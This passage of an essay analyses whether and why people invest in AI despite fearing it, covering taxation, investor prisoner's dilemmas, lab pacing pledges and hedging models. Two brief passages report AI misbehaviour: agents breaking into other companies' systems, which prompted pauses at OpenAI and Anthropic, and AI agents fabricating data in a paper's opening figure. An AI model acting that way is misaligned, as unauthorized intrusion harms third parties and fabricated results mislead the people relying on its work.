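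Running an AI model also costs money, even when its weights are free. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after it introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Data center owners can profit whichever model wins, so Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are less exposed to open-weight competition than OpenAI or Anthropic, though they would suffer if they built more capacity than anyone could use. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

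### Taxes, public stakes and nationalization

Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would intervene if an AI company did keep a large share of the gains. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today because they think the economy needs entrepreneurs might object less to taxing plutocrats who no longer had any work to do.

Trammell and Patel agree that one of the main objections to redistribution would weaken, since nobody would need the reward of high pay to work hard. But governments have seldom chosen to reduce inequality by much. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. AI could make revolution harder if the state had robot soldiers that would never change sides.

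Taxes would have to be severe to make premise 3 true. If AI shares return 30% a year for ten years, $100 grows to $1,379 without a wealth tax. If the government takes 5% of the holding at the end of every year, it grows to $825, compared with $216 for an untaxed investment that returns 8%. A higher tax could bring the owners' returns below the growth rate of the economy. Their share of all wealth would then shrink, but they could still grow richer in dollars.

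Owners could also move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a lower-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its rate. With returns of 100%, it would take a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need skilled local workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments could tax capital heavily only under an international agreement, which would be hard to get. Mowshowitz is less worried, because governments can forbid capital to leave and powerful countries can pressure small ones. Albrecht objects that taxing capital while people still have jobs would reduce investment and so lower their wages. That might persuade governments to wait.

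A government could instead take partial ownership of the companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay by Trammell and Ho (2026) for Epoch AI, compares proposals by how much control they would give citizens over capital. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would give them very little. A sovereign wealth fund would make the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" would make every citizen one. The proposal that goes furthest would also give citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike. Trammell and Ho include the switches mainly to take the principle of citizen control to its limit.

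The case for giving people more than cash is that a state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needed. Trammell and Ho say this may be too fatalistic, because every rich country already supports large numbers of people who do not work, especially the old. Another objection is that people who want the security of owning shares could buy them with their basic income. But some would save too little, and small investors can't easily buy into private companies.

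Trammell and Ho deliberately leave aside how the state would raise the money, which is what existing shareholders would care about most. If a government buys 20% of a laboratory at the market price, existing shareholders lose nothing. If it makes the laboratory give it new shares until it owns 20%, every existing stake shrinks by a fifth. A shareholder might well prefer either to a 50% tax on profits. The switches could lower the share price more than any of these measures, because nobody would pay much for a data center that strangers could turn off.

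If the United States nationalized an AI company outright, the Constitution would require the government to pay shareholders just compensation. They would lose their future gains but receive roughly the current value of their shares. Shareholders may have more to fear from a government that controls a company without buying it. Manidis and Roberts expect America and China to do this to their leading laboratories without announcing a nationalization. In their account, the state would secretly use the most advanced models, which the laboratories would develop "for statecraft, not cash flow". American courts usually award no compensation when a rule only makes a company less profitable, so shareholders could keep their shares but lose most of the income they expected from them.

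### What each grade of disruption would leave

For an investor deciding what to hold, the main outcomes look like this:

| | Cash | Broad share funds | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | Keeps its value if inflation stays low, and buys more if AI makes goods cheaper, but misses the growth in profits | Probably gain, as profits grow at the expense of wages, though some companies in the fund fail and the fastest-growing private ones may be missing | Could multiply many times, or disappoint badly if competition passes the benefits to users |
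| **Reordering** | Unaffected by a takeover of the laboratories, but exposed to high inflation or a change of currency | Lose part of their value to taxes on capital, and keep the rest if the new rules still recognize shares | The likeliest target for special taxes, free public stakes and government control; owners may keep nearly everything or almost nothing |
| **Collapse** | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless |

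## Why one investor's refusal changes little

Collapse would make cash and AI shares equally worthless, so fear of it gives an investor no reason to choose one over the other. An investor would still have a reason to stay out of AI if doing so made collapse less likely. Premise 4 is that investors' money makes the upheaval more likely or brings it sooner. This can be true of investors as a group even if almost none of them makes a practical difference individually. An investor can therefore buy AI shares while believing that AI may ruin everyone and wishing that nobody would fund it.

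### An example with $1,000

Suppose an investor with $1,000 has already put $900 into ordinary assets, such as shares in hotels and supermarkets, and must decide whether to put the last $100 into AI shares or more of the same. The payouts below are multiples of what each asset cost.

| | Ordinary times | Displacement | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout of ordinary assets | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Payout of AI shares | 1.1 | 4 | 0 |
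| Chance if everyone funds AI | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance if everyone refuses | 90% | 8% | 2% |

An investor who buys the AI shares ends up with $900 × 1.2 + $100 × 1.1 = $1,190 in ordinary times, $900 × 0.6 + $100 × 4 = $940 after displacement, and nothing after collapse. If everyone else funds AI too, the investor's expected wealth is 0.6 × $1,190 + 0.3 × $940 = $996. The other three cases work the same way.

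| | Everyone else funds AI | Everyone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This investor funds AI | $996 | $1,146 |
| This investor refuses | $900 | $1,128 |

The investor expects $96 more from funding AI than from refusing in the first column, and about $18 more in the second. Everyone else faces the same choice, so everyone funds AI and expects $996, although each could have expected $1,128 if everyone had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the others do, but all of them do worse when everyone chooses it than when no one does.

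The chance of collapse doesn't affect the investor's decision, because the choice of assets makes no difference after collapse. Moving $100 from ordinary assets to AI shares loses $10 in ordinary times and gains $340 after displacement, so it pays whenever displacement is more than 1/34 as likely as ordinary times. If the chances were 30% ordinary times, 15% displacement and 55% collapse, the investor would still gain $48 on average by funding AI. Counting the investor's life as well as the money wouldn't change the decision, since the investor is as likely to die whether or not they invest.

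The result depends on some assumptions more than others. AI shares don't have to do nearly as well as the table supposes. When everyone else funds AI, they need to pay only a little more than 0.8 times their cost after displacement, because ordinary assets pay just 0.6. (Expected wealth also counts a dollar the same in good times and bad, which leaves out a further reason to own AI shares.)

The payout of 0.6 is much more questionable. Many economists expect owners to gain from displacement, and a broad share fund might well rise. If displacement left ordinary assets unharmed, with a payout of 1.2, investors would be only $18 better off if they all refused. With a payout of 1.3, they would do slightly better if they all funded AI, despite the extra risk of collapse. An investor who expects AI to lift the whole stock market therefore has no financial reason to want others to stop.

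The example also assumes that one person's $100 can't change the chances. If everyone else funds AI, an investor gains by refusing only if their own money accounts for more than about 42% of the difference between the two sets of chances. The money of someone with $1,000 accounts for far less than that.

### Spending to keep up

Large technology companies often say they spend to avoid falling behind. On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher. In October 2026, Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a similar reason for investing early: "By the time you need it,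 it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

Investing in AI can make sense for a company even if AI never earns it an extra dollar. For a company that might lose a $2 trillion business to a rival's AI, spending $200 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than ten percentage points. Google has reason to think this way because people who get their answers from another company's chatbot don't see the ads next to Google's search results.

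But if all its rivals spend $200 billion too, each company may be about as safe as it was before. In that case, customers get better AI, but shareholders have paid for a race that gave no company an advantage. The recent fall in the four big spenders' free cash flow is consistent with such a race, but it would also occur if they were all building something very profitable.

These executives were comparing two risks to their own companies and left out the risk to the economy. A company that considered only itself would spend the same amount whether or not it expected an upheaval.

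Fund managers feel a similar pressure because clients compare them with an index. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If those shares rise 30% in a year and everything else rises 5%, the index gains about 15%, while a manager who owns no AI shares gains 5%. The manager may be right that AI shares will crash, but clients can leave long before then.

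During the dot-com boom, Tony Dye, who ran investments at the British firm Phillips & Drew, thought technology shares were absurdly expensive and kept his clients' money out of them. The firm fell behind its competitors and lost clients, and Dye left in early March 2000, days before technology shares peaked. John Maynard Keynes had described this incentive to follow other investors in 1936, writing that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

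Index fund managers cannot refuse, because they must buy whatever enters the index. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit from listing after SpaceX, because investors would already have seen how new rules for admitting companies to indexes work in practice.

### Firms that lay off their own customers

Companies that use AI may face the same kind of trap. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that automate even though they foresee that layoffs will shrink their own market.

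In the model, several identical firms sell to the public, and each decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. A firm that automates saves on wages. The workers it lays off then spend less at all the firms, so its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an example that can be put in dollars. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automation saves $70. Laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. Split equally among seven firms, that loss is only $5 for the firm that automates.

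Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. Suppose the cost of integrating AI rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until the next task would cost $70 − $5 = $65 to integrate, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Compared with no automation, each of the seven firms earns about $6.10 more per task at 35% but only $1.60 more at 65%. Competition therefore eliminates almost three quarters of the owners' gain, and it hurts workers too.

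Each firm makes the most profit by automating 65% of its tasks, whatever the others do, so automating less would lower its profit without leading them to automate less. An agreement among four of the seven firms would help only partly, because those four would automate 50% of their tasks while the other three stayed at 65%. A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because the level that makes the most profit before tax also makes the most after it. A tax of $30 on every automated task would work, because it would charge each firm for the sales its automation takes from rivals.

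Better AI makes the problem worse in the model. When AI also produces more than a worker, each firm hopes to take sales from the others by automating first, but these gains cancel out once all the firms have automated.

The model matters for premise 3 because it shows how shareholders could lose from displacement even if courts and markets work perfectly. It is only a theory, though, and some of its assumptions favor the result. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the trap shrinks if owners do spend, and reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, in which case firms automate too little. They expect the trap to appear as falling profits during mass layoffs, and say that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require.

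### What Marx and Schumpeter expected

Karl Marx noticed the same conflict in notebooks from 1857–58, later published as the *Grundrisse*. Each capitalist wants his own workers to live frugally, but regards everyone else's workers as customers. In *Capital*, Marx applied similar reasoning to machinery. The first manufacturer to install a better machine can undercut its competitors and earn an extra profit. The competitors then have to install the machine too, the price falls, and the extra profit disappears. Marx thought the average rate of profit would also tend to fall, because he believed profit came from labor and each factory now used less labor. Most economists reject that last step, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

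Marx also described capitalists who asked the government to restrain them. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They said competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year.

Joseph Schumpeter also thought capitalism would undermine itself, but for different reasons. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep ruining established firms. Some capitalists lose and others gain, so they share no interest in stopping the process. A canal owner, for example, opposes the railroad that its owner wants to build. Schumpeter expected the danger to come later, from politics. As large corporations replaced owner-managers with salaried executives and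 scattered shareholders, he argued, fewer people would care enough about private property to defend it.

An investor who expects AI to hurt most of their other holdings is in the situation Marx described, and would gain if everyone stopped funding AI. If they instead expect AI to ruin some companies and enrich others, as Schumpeter described, they only have to own the companies that benefit. Aschenbrenner's fund is an extreme example of this second approach.

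### People who own a little of everything

Some investors own shares in both the companies that gain from AI and the companies that lose. When an AI company takes business from a software company, an index fund that holds the whole market gains on its AI shares and loses on its software shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Investors like these should care about the total profit of all the companies they own. In the layoff model, someone who owned all seven firms would want each to stop at 35%.

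Investors seldom try to bring about an AI slowdown, partly because they may not want one. If about 40% of a fund is tied to AI and a slowdown halved the price of those shares, the fund would lose 20% of its value. The other 60% would have to rise by a third to make up for it. An owner would need to be very worried about AI's effect on the rest of the portfolio, or about collapse, to accept that loss.

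Even an index fund company that favored a slowdown would gain little by fighting for one. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that such companies spend too little on influencing the businesses they own, because nearly all the benefit goes to their clients. Suppose a company manages $10 trillion for a yearly fee of 0.05%. If it raised the value of its holdings by 1%, clients would gain $100 billion, but its yearly fees would rise by only $50 million. Clients of rival index funds would gain proportionally as much and pay nothing for the effort.

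Outside shareholders also generally can't outvote the founders at some of the most important companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most Anthropic shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement.

Finally, several owners who agreed to make competing companies produce less would look like a cartel. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. A fund manager who followed that case would hesitate to ask Google and Microsoft to train fewer models.

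### Slowing down if rivals do

AI laboratories have said they face the same problem. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in *When AI builds itself* that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but thought this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company was ahead without starting the wider discussion the world needed.

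In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. Like the potters of 1863, the signers wanted the government's help to do what competition kept them from doing on their own.

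In the $1,000 example, each investor ends up with $1,128 if everyone stops funding AI and $996 if everyone continues, so all should be willing to sign such an agreement. But once the others have stopped, an investor who secretly keeps funding AI gains $18. The agreement can hold only if investors expect to lose more than that when caught cheating.

The temptation to break a pause is far greater for a laboratory, because one that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also noted that someone would have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it, and that countries took decades to build such arrangements for nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposed pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

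Even talking about a slowdown carries legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust investigations may discourage laboratories from cooperating on safety even where this would clearly be useful. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless urged laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments.

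Laboratories have sometimes paused work without waiting for others to do the same. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work, and Anthropic some training and cybersecurity tests, after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In Fortune's view (2026), the two companies were competing to seem more careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a better model. The pauses suggest that competition leaves a laboratory some room to be cautious, at least briefly and after an embarrassing accident.

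A promise to stop if everyone else stops also commits a company to little when few people expect the others to stop. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The company could have made this promise purely for publicity. The best evidence of sincerity would be expensive work to get everyone else to stop. Anthropic has promised research into how to verify a slowdown, which is a start, but a small expense for a company of its size.

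Buyers in Anthropic's IPO had little reason to fear that the company would give up its position for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow development unilaterally, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its AI learned to improve itself. A slowdown that bound every laboratory would also worry shareholders much less than one that bound only Anthropic, since no competitor could use the time to take its customers.

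### Funders who are large enough to matter

Most of the money for AI comes from a few companies, and not all of them can claim that their contribution is negligible. Amazon alone accounts for about 30% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. It also promised about two fifths of the money in OpenAI's spring funding round.

The incentives are different for funders of this size. Suppose four equal companies provide all the money, and each is responsible for a quarter of the change in the odds. If the other three fund AI, a company that refuses makes the world a little safer, which raises its expected wealth to $957 for every $1,000 it started with. It would still do better by joining them, with $996. But if the other three refuse, a company no longer gains by funding AI alone, because it would expect about $1,109, compared with $1,128 if it also refused.

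Each company then does best by doing what the others do, and the conditional promises make much more sense. Four companies that trusted one another could stop without a way to punish cheats, but a million small investors would need one. How far this applies to the real companies depends on how much of the danger each one causes, which nobody knows, and on whether another investor would replace it. The strong demand for Anthropic's IPO suggests that other investors had plenty of money ready. A company that provides scarce chips or data centers is harder to replace than one that provides only cash.

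Additional money may also matter less to a laboratory that already has a lot of it. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion before the IPO. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so it needed more investment or much more revenue to carry out its plans.

### "It will happen anyway"

People who fund AI often say that someone else would if they did not. This may be true, but it is also convenient to believe, and everyone who contributes to the outcome can say it at the same time.

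The argument that one investor's refusal changes little is much stronger financially than morally. Suppose the world puts $1 trillion into AI, and every dollar contributes equally to the example's increase in the chance of collapse, from 2% to 10%. Then $100 raises the chance by about one in 125 billion. An investor who values their own life at $10 million has an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a cent, and can sensibly ignore it. But if collapse would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the same $100 causes an average of 0.066 deaths, or about one for every $1,500 invested. The eight-point increase is invented, and the effect would be smaller if other investors would have provided the money. Even if the true number of deaths per dollar were a hundred times lower, an investor who cared about strangers could hardly call it negligible.

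The argument also treats AI as a single thing that either arrives or doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters which laboratory gets the money, even if powerful AI is certain to come. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because it is a reason to fund Anthropic. Every laboratory can also tell its investors that it is the careful one.

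People who would like to stop but see no point in stopping alone should welcome rules that bind everyone, so their response to such rules is one way to test whether powerlessness is really what holds them back. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" come close to passing this test. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz fails it, having helped start Leading the Future in 2025, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict AI regulation. Its partners have said openly that they want AI to advance quickly, so they don't need to justify their investments by claiming that they are powerless to stop it.

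## Owning AI as insurance against AI

Someone who fears AI may want to own more AI shares as a hedge, which is an asset people hold because it pays most when their other income or wealth falls. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and puts $15,000 of savings into AI shares. If AI halves her pay, she loses $30,000 a year. If the shares rise to five times their cost at the same time, she gains $60,000, which replaces two years of lost pay.

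Someone whose work AI could take over might buy shares in AI companies even if she expected to lose money. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that AI takes over her work and the shares pay five times their cost, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and they pay half their cost. The average payout is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 times the cost, so she expects to lose 5%. People accept a larger expected loss when they insure a house, because the money comes when they need it most.

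The translator buys AI shares because she expects an upheaval, which under premise 5 would normally be a reason not to fund AI. She has to reject premise 3, since the shares must keep their value when her wages fall. Premise 1 doesn't quite describe her either, because she will accept a lower average return if the money comes when she needs it.

Most workers can afford to insure only a small part of their future wages. A 30-year-old who earns $60,000 and plans to work for another 35 years has future wages worth about $980,000 today, at a discount rate of 5%. If AI halved those wages, the worker would lose about $490,000 of that value. Someone with $20,000 in savings could make up the loss only by putting all of it into AI shares that then rose to almost 26 times their purchase price.

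Older people own much more and have fewer years of wages left to lose. According to Fortune (2026), American baby boomers own shares worth more than $25 trillion, while Generation Z has $6 trillion in total wealth. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser quoted in the article, said AI could be "incredibly dangerous" for younger workers but "actually great" for older investors if it keeps share prices rising.

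### Innovators who are not in the market yet

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models this kind of risk in an economy where each generation brings new inventions. The inventions let new companies take profits from old ones and make older workers' skills less valuable.

In an example Leonid Kogan gave in HuffPost's *Innovation Poses Risks for Older Workers and Firms*, households consume an average of $100,000 a year. Ten years later, the same households consume $120,000, but new, more successful ones consume $200,000. With four old households for every new one, the average is now $136,000. People appear to be 36% better off, but the original households gained only 20%. A more disruptive wave of inventions could leave them worse off than when they started.

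The original households would be safe if they owned part of the newcomers' companies. But someone who will found a company in 2035 can't sell shares in it today. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't trade a claim on a risk they face. Buying shares in companies that already innovate helps only partly. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) points out that innovators can't sell claims on their future ideas, so some of the gains never reach shareholders.

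Investors can still buy shares in the existing companies that innovation hurts least. These tend to be growth companies, whose share prices depend heavily on future profits, rather than value companies, whose share prices are low relative to their current assets or earnings. If investors want growth shares for protection, they will accept lower average returns on them, which could help explain why value shares have historically earned more.

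*The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Panageas, Kogan and Garleanu, 2009), which presents an earlier version of the same theory, found that the risk of displacement makes people reluctant to own existing companies in general, because newcomers threaten those companies' profits. A worker who fears AI therefore has reason to buy shares only in companies that would gain from it.

### Chen's singularity

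*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, applied this theory to a sudden leap in AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper.

The model has a typical household and a group of AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private shares that the household can't buy. In most years the economy grows by 2%, but each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", in which AI becomes much more productive and the household loses much of its income to it.

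Suppose the household consumes $70 of every $100 the economy produces. In a singularity, output rises by 50%, to $150, but the household's share halves, from 70% to 35%. The household now consumes $52.50, 25% less than before. The owners' consumption more than triples, from $30 to $97.50.

An extra dollar matters more to a poorer household, and how much more depends on the household's risk aversion, which Chen sets at 4. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to consumption raised to the power −4. Consumption after the singularity is 75% of its earlier level, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before. With a risk aversion of 2, it would be worth about 1.8 times as much.

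AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends rise by 50%, so AI dividends grow to 0.32/0.15 × 1.5 = 3.2 times their old level. (The match with the earlier 3.2 is a coincidence.) Other companies' share falls from 85% to 68%, but their dividends still grow to 0.68/0.85 × 1.5 = 1.2 times their old level.

Multiplying the two effects shows how well each kind of share insures the household. After the singularity, AI dividends are about ten times as valuable to the household as before, and other dividends are about four times as valuable. The household will therefore pay more for AI shares beforehand. The last two columns give share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

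| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it means extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With no chance of a singularity, AI and non-AI shares would both trade at about 9.5 times dividends. A 1% yearly chance, or 26% over thirty years, would nearly triple the price of AI shares.

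Most of the gap between 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for other shares comes from the household's fear of becoming poorer. If the household lost only a third of its share of output, its consumption would stay the same, and the same calculation would give about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for others. This smaller gap exists only because AI dividends grow faster.

Fear of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance. In Chen's model, if a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the shares pay out less often. If every singularity meant extinction, AI shares and other shares would both trade at about 8.6 times dividends, so an investor who feared AI only because it might kill everyone would pay nothing extra for AI shares.

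### What the model leaves out

Chen's household buys listed AI shares because it can't buy the private ones. If it could, it would share directly in the owners' gains, and most of the extra price of listed shares would disappear. Markets have become somewhat more complete. Anthropic's public offering let anyone with a brokerage account buy its shares. An order by President Trump, discussed on the podcast Capitalisn't, was meant to make it easier for American retirement plans to offer private equity. By Chen's reasoning, such changes should lower the extra price of AI shares, but households still can't buy shares in AI companies that haven't been founded yet.

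In one of Chen's more extreme cases, output rises tenfold while the household's consumption halves. Insurance then becomes so valuable that the formula gives no finite price for AI shares. Real households have limited budgets, so this suggests that the model fails for the largest upheavals, where the puzzle is most interesting.

Taxes could provide the same insurance. In the tenfold case, if the government taxed the AI owners at 30%, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. People who trusted their government to do this would have much less reason to buy AI shares.

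The way the paper was written calls for some caution. Chen wrote a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the paper in response to the test results. The tests twice found fabricated data in the opening figure. Under Proposition 3, a sufficiently cautious household would pay to stop AI even if a good singularity were more likely than a bad one, but would let AI go ahead if it could insure itself fully. In the human-written preface, Chen says that this is wrong as stated and holds only without extinction risk. The model also gives extinction a utility of zero and every possible life a negative utility, which oddly implies that the household would be better off dead.

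The prices in the table don't depend on Proposition 3, and anyone can reproduce them in a spreadsheet from the stated assumptions. But those assumptions may not describe real investors, in particular Chen's assumption that the people who set share prices would become poorer.

A singularity might make many of the largest shareholders richer rather than poorer. If it raised an investor's consumption by 25%, an extra dollar would be worth only 1.25⁻⁴, or 0.41, times as much to them as before. AI shares would then pay most when the investor least needed the money, which is the opposite of insurance. A retired couple with a large portfolio and no wages might still buy them, but only for the expected profit.

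### A race to be rich in time

The household in Chen's model wants to protect its consumption. People might also save because their wealth when AI takes over could determine how much of the new economy they control. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this motive.

In Maresca's model, transformative AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of control depends on its wealth at that moment. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer than the others controls 10% more of AI's labor. If control rose more than proportionally with wealth, the same household might control 21% more, or even 46%.

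Every household therefore wants to be wealthier than the others when AI arrives. But they all start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they save the same amount and none moves ahead of the rest in wealth. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off saving less.

The race leads households to save about 80% of everything the economy produces at first. Without it, they would use up their savings for years because they expect to be much richer later. One-year interest rates are about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecasts of AI's arrival households believe, compared with 3% without the race. Rates have to be this high because owning capital gives a household a claim on AI's labor and lending money doesn't. The return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it, but households accept the low return for the sake of that claim.

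Only a few people, who were already very rich, save 80% of their income because of AI, and interest rates are nowhere near 10%. Maresca calls the predicted savings "admittedly extreme" and expects they would be moderated by limits on borrowing and differences in beliefs. The model may describe a few people's motive, but there is little sign of it in the economy as a whole.

Maresca's model would give people who believed it a strong reason to invest, but no particular reason to invest in AI. In the model, any capital counts toward a household's share of AI's labor, so an apartment building is as useful as a stake in OpenAI.

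### When the hedge would fail

AI shares would not help in a collapse. In a reordering, heavy taxes on AI companies might take much of the translator's gain, though she could get some of it back in benefits.

The hedge can also fail in milder conditions. Competition between laboratories could pass most of AI's value to customers. The translator would then lose half her pay to an AI that costs almost nothing to use, while her shares in its maker did not rise. If AI disappointed investors instead, share prices could fall and start a recession, and she might lose both her savings and her job. People who work for an AI company and own its shares are more exposed to this risk, because their pay and savings depend on the same company.

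Venture funding is even harder to explain as insurance. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) presents a later and broader model in which investors can buy into young companies before they reach the stock market. These are the companies that will displace the old ones, but a venture fund is unreliable insurance because it can back only a few of them, and nearly all the gains go to a tiny number.

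Suppose ten of 3,000 AI start-ups will become giants, and a fund picks 30 of the 3,000 at random. It has a 90% chance of missing all ten, in which case its investors suffer the displacement without owning any of the companies that cause it. Gârleanu and Panageas conclude that a stake in new ventures adds risks of its own and may not be an effective hedge. They expect land and commodities to do better because both old and new companies need them. In an earlier draft, Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), however, more disruption makes private equity more attractive because such holdings partly offset the risk to listed shares.

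The objection is weaker for investors who bought into Anthropic in 2026, when it was already one of the leading laboratories. But most of them were funds, which have no wages to insure. Fund managers receive a share of the gains even if those gains don't come when their clients' other income falls.

Insurance makes more sense for some of the companies that fund AI. Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023, and that stake should become more valuable if Claude draws people away from Google's search ads. Similar reasoning could apply to a government that depends on taxing wages. Singapore, which invests in Anthropic through GIC, could use the returns to offset lost tax revenue if its office workers started to earn less.

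### Why high prices prove little

Chen suggests that a hedging motive may help explain why AI shares are expensive. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many AI and technology companies, has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But Chen notes that the Nasdaq also includes many companies that have little to do with AI, that the S&P 500 includes many that do, and that part of the difference comes from faster earnings growth.

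Ordinary optimism could produce the same prices. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year and expects dividends to grow by 2.3% a year will pay 13.3 times the current dividend. If the same investor expects growth of 6%, the price rises to 26.5 times the dividend. Less than four percentage points of extra expected growth therefore has the same effect on the price as Chen's singularity. Investors who have watched Anthropic's revenue grow hardly need to fear unemployment to pay a high price.

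Returns might be a better test than prices of whether investors buy AI-exposed shares as insurance. Investors accept low average returns on a good hedge, so if that is why they buy these shares, the shares should earn less than others over time.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found the opposite. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how fast AI use grew each week between January 2024 and April 2026. They then checked which companies' shares tended to rise when AI use grew quickly. The fifth of companies that showed this tendency most strongly went on to return 0.6 percentage points a week more than the fifth that showed it least. Compounded over a year, that difference would be about 37%.

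These high returns seem to count against the insurance explanation, but they cover a short period in which AI improved a great deal. Borri and colleagues note that investors may have changed their minds about which companies AI would help. If so, the high returns were partly a surprise rather than something investors had demanded in advance. Growing demand for insurance could also have raised returns. In Chen's table, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends rises 71% when the yearly chance of a singularity rises from 0.5% to 1%. Investors who already owned the shares would have made a large profit from that change, while later buyers should expect lower returns.

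The companies in the study are also a strange group to buy as protection from AI. Exposure was most positive in retail, so "exposed" doesn't simply mean that a company makes AI. Jobs heavy in non-routine analysis tended to be in companies and industries with less positive exposure. Better AI may therefore hurt both the career and the savings of an analyst who owns shares in their employer.

### Looking for the hedgers

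A few people say they buy AI shares as insurance, as one would expect if the motive is real. *The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI*, a post on the personal-finance blog Financial Samurai, argues that parents should invest in the companies that may take their children's jobs. The blogger plans to secretly set aside $250,000 in AI investments for his son by the time the boy is 23, "to help him survive".

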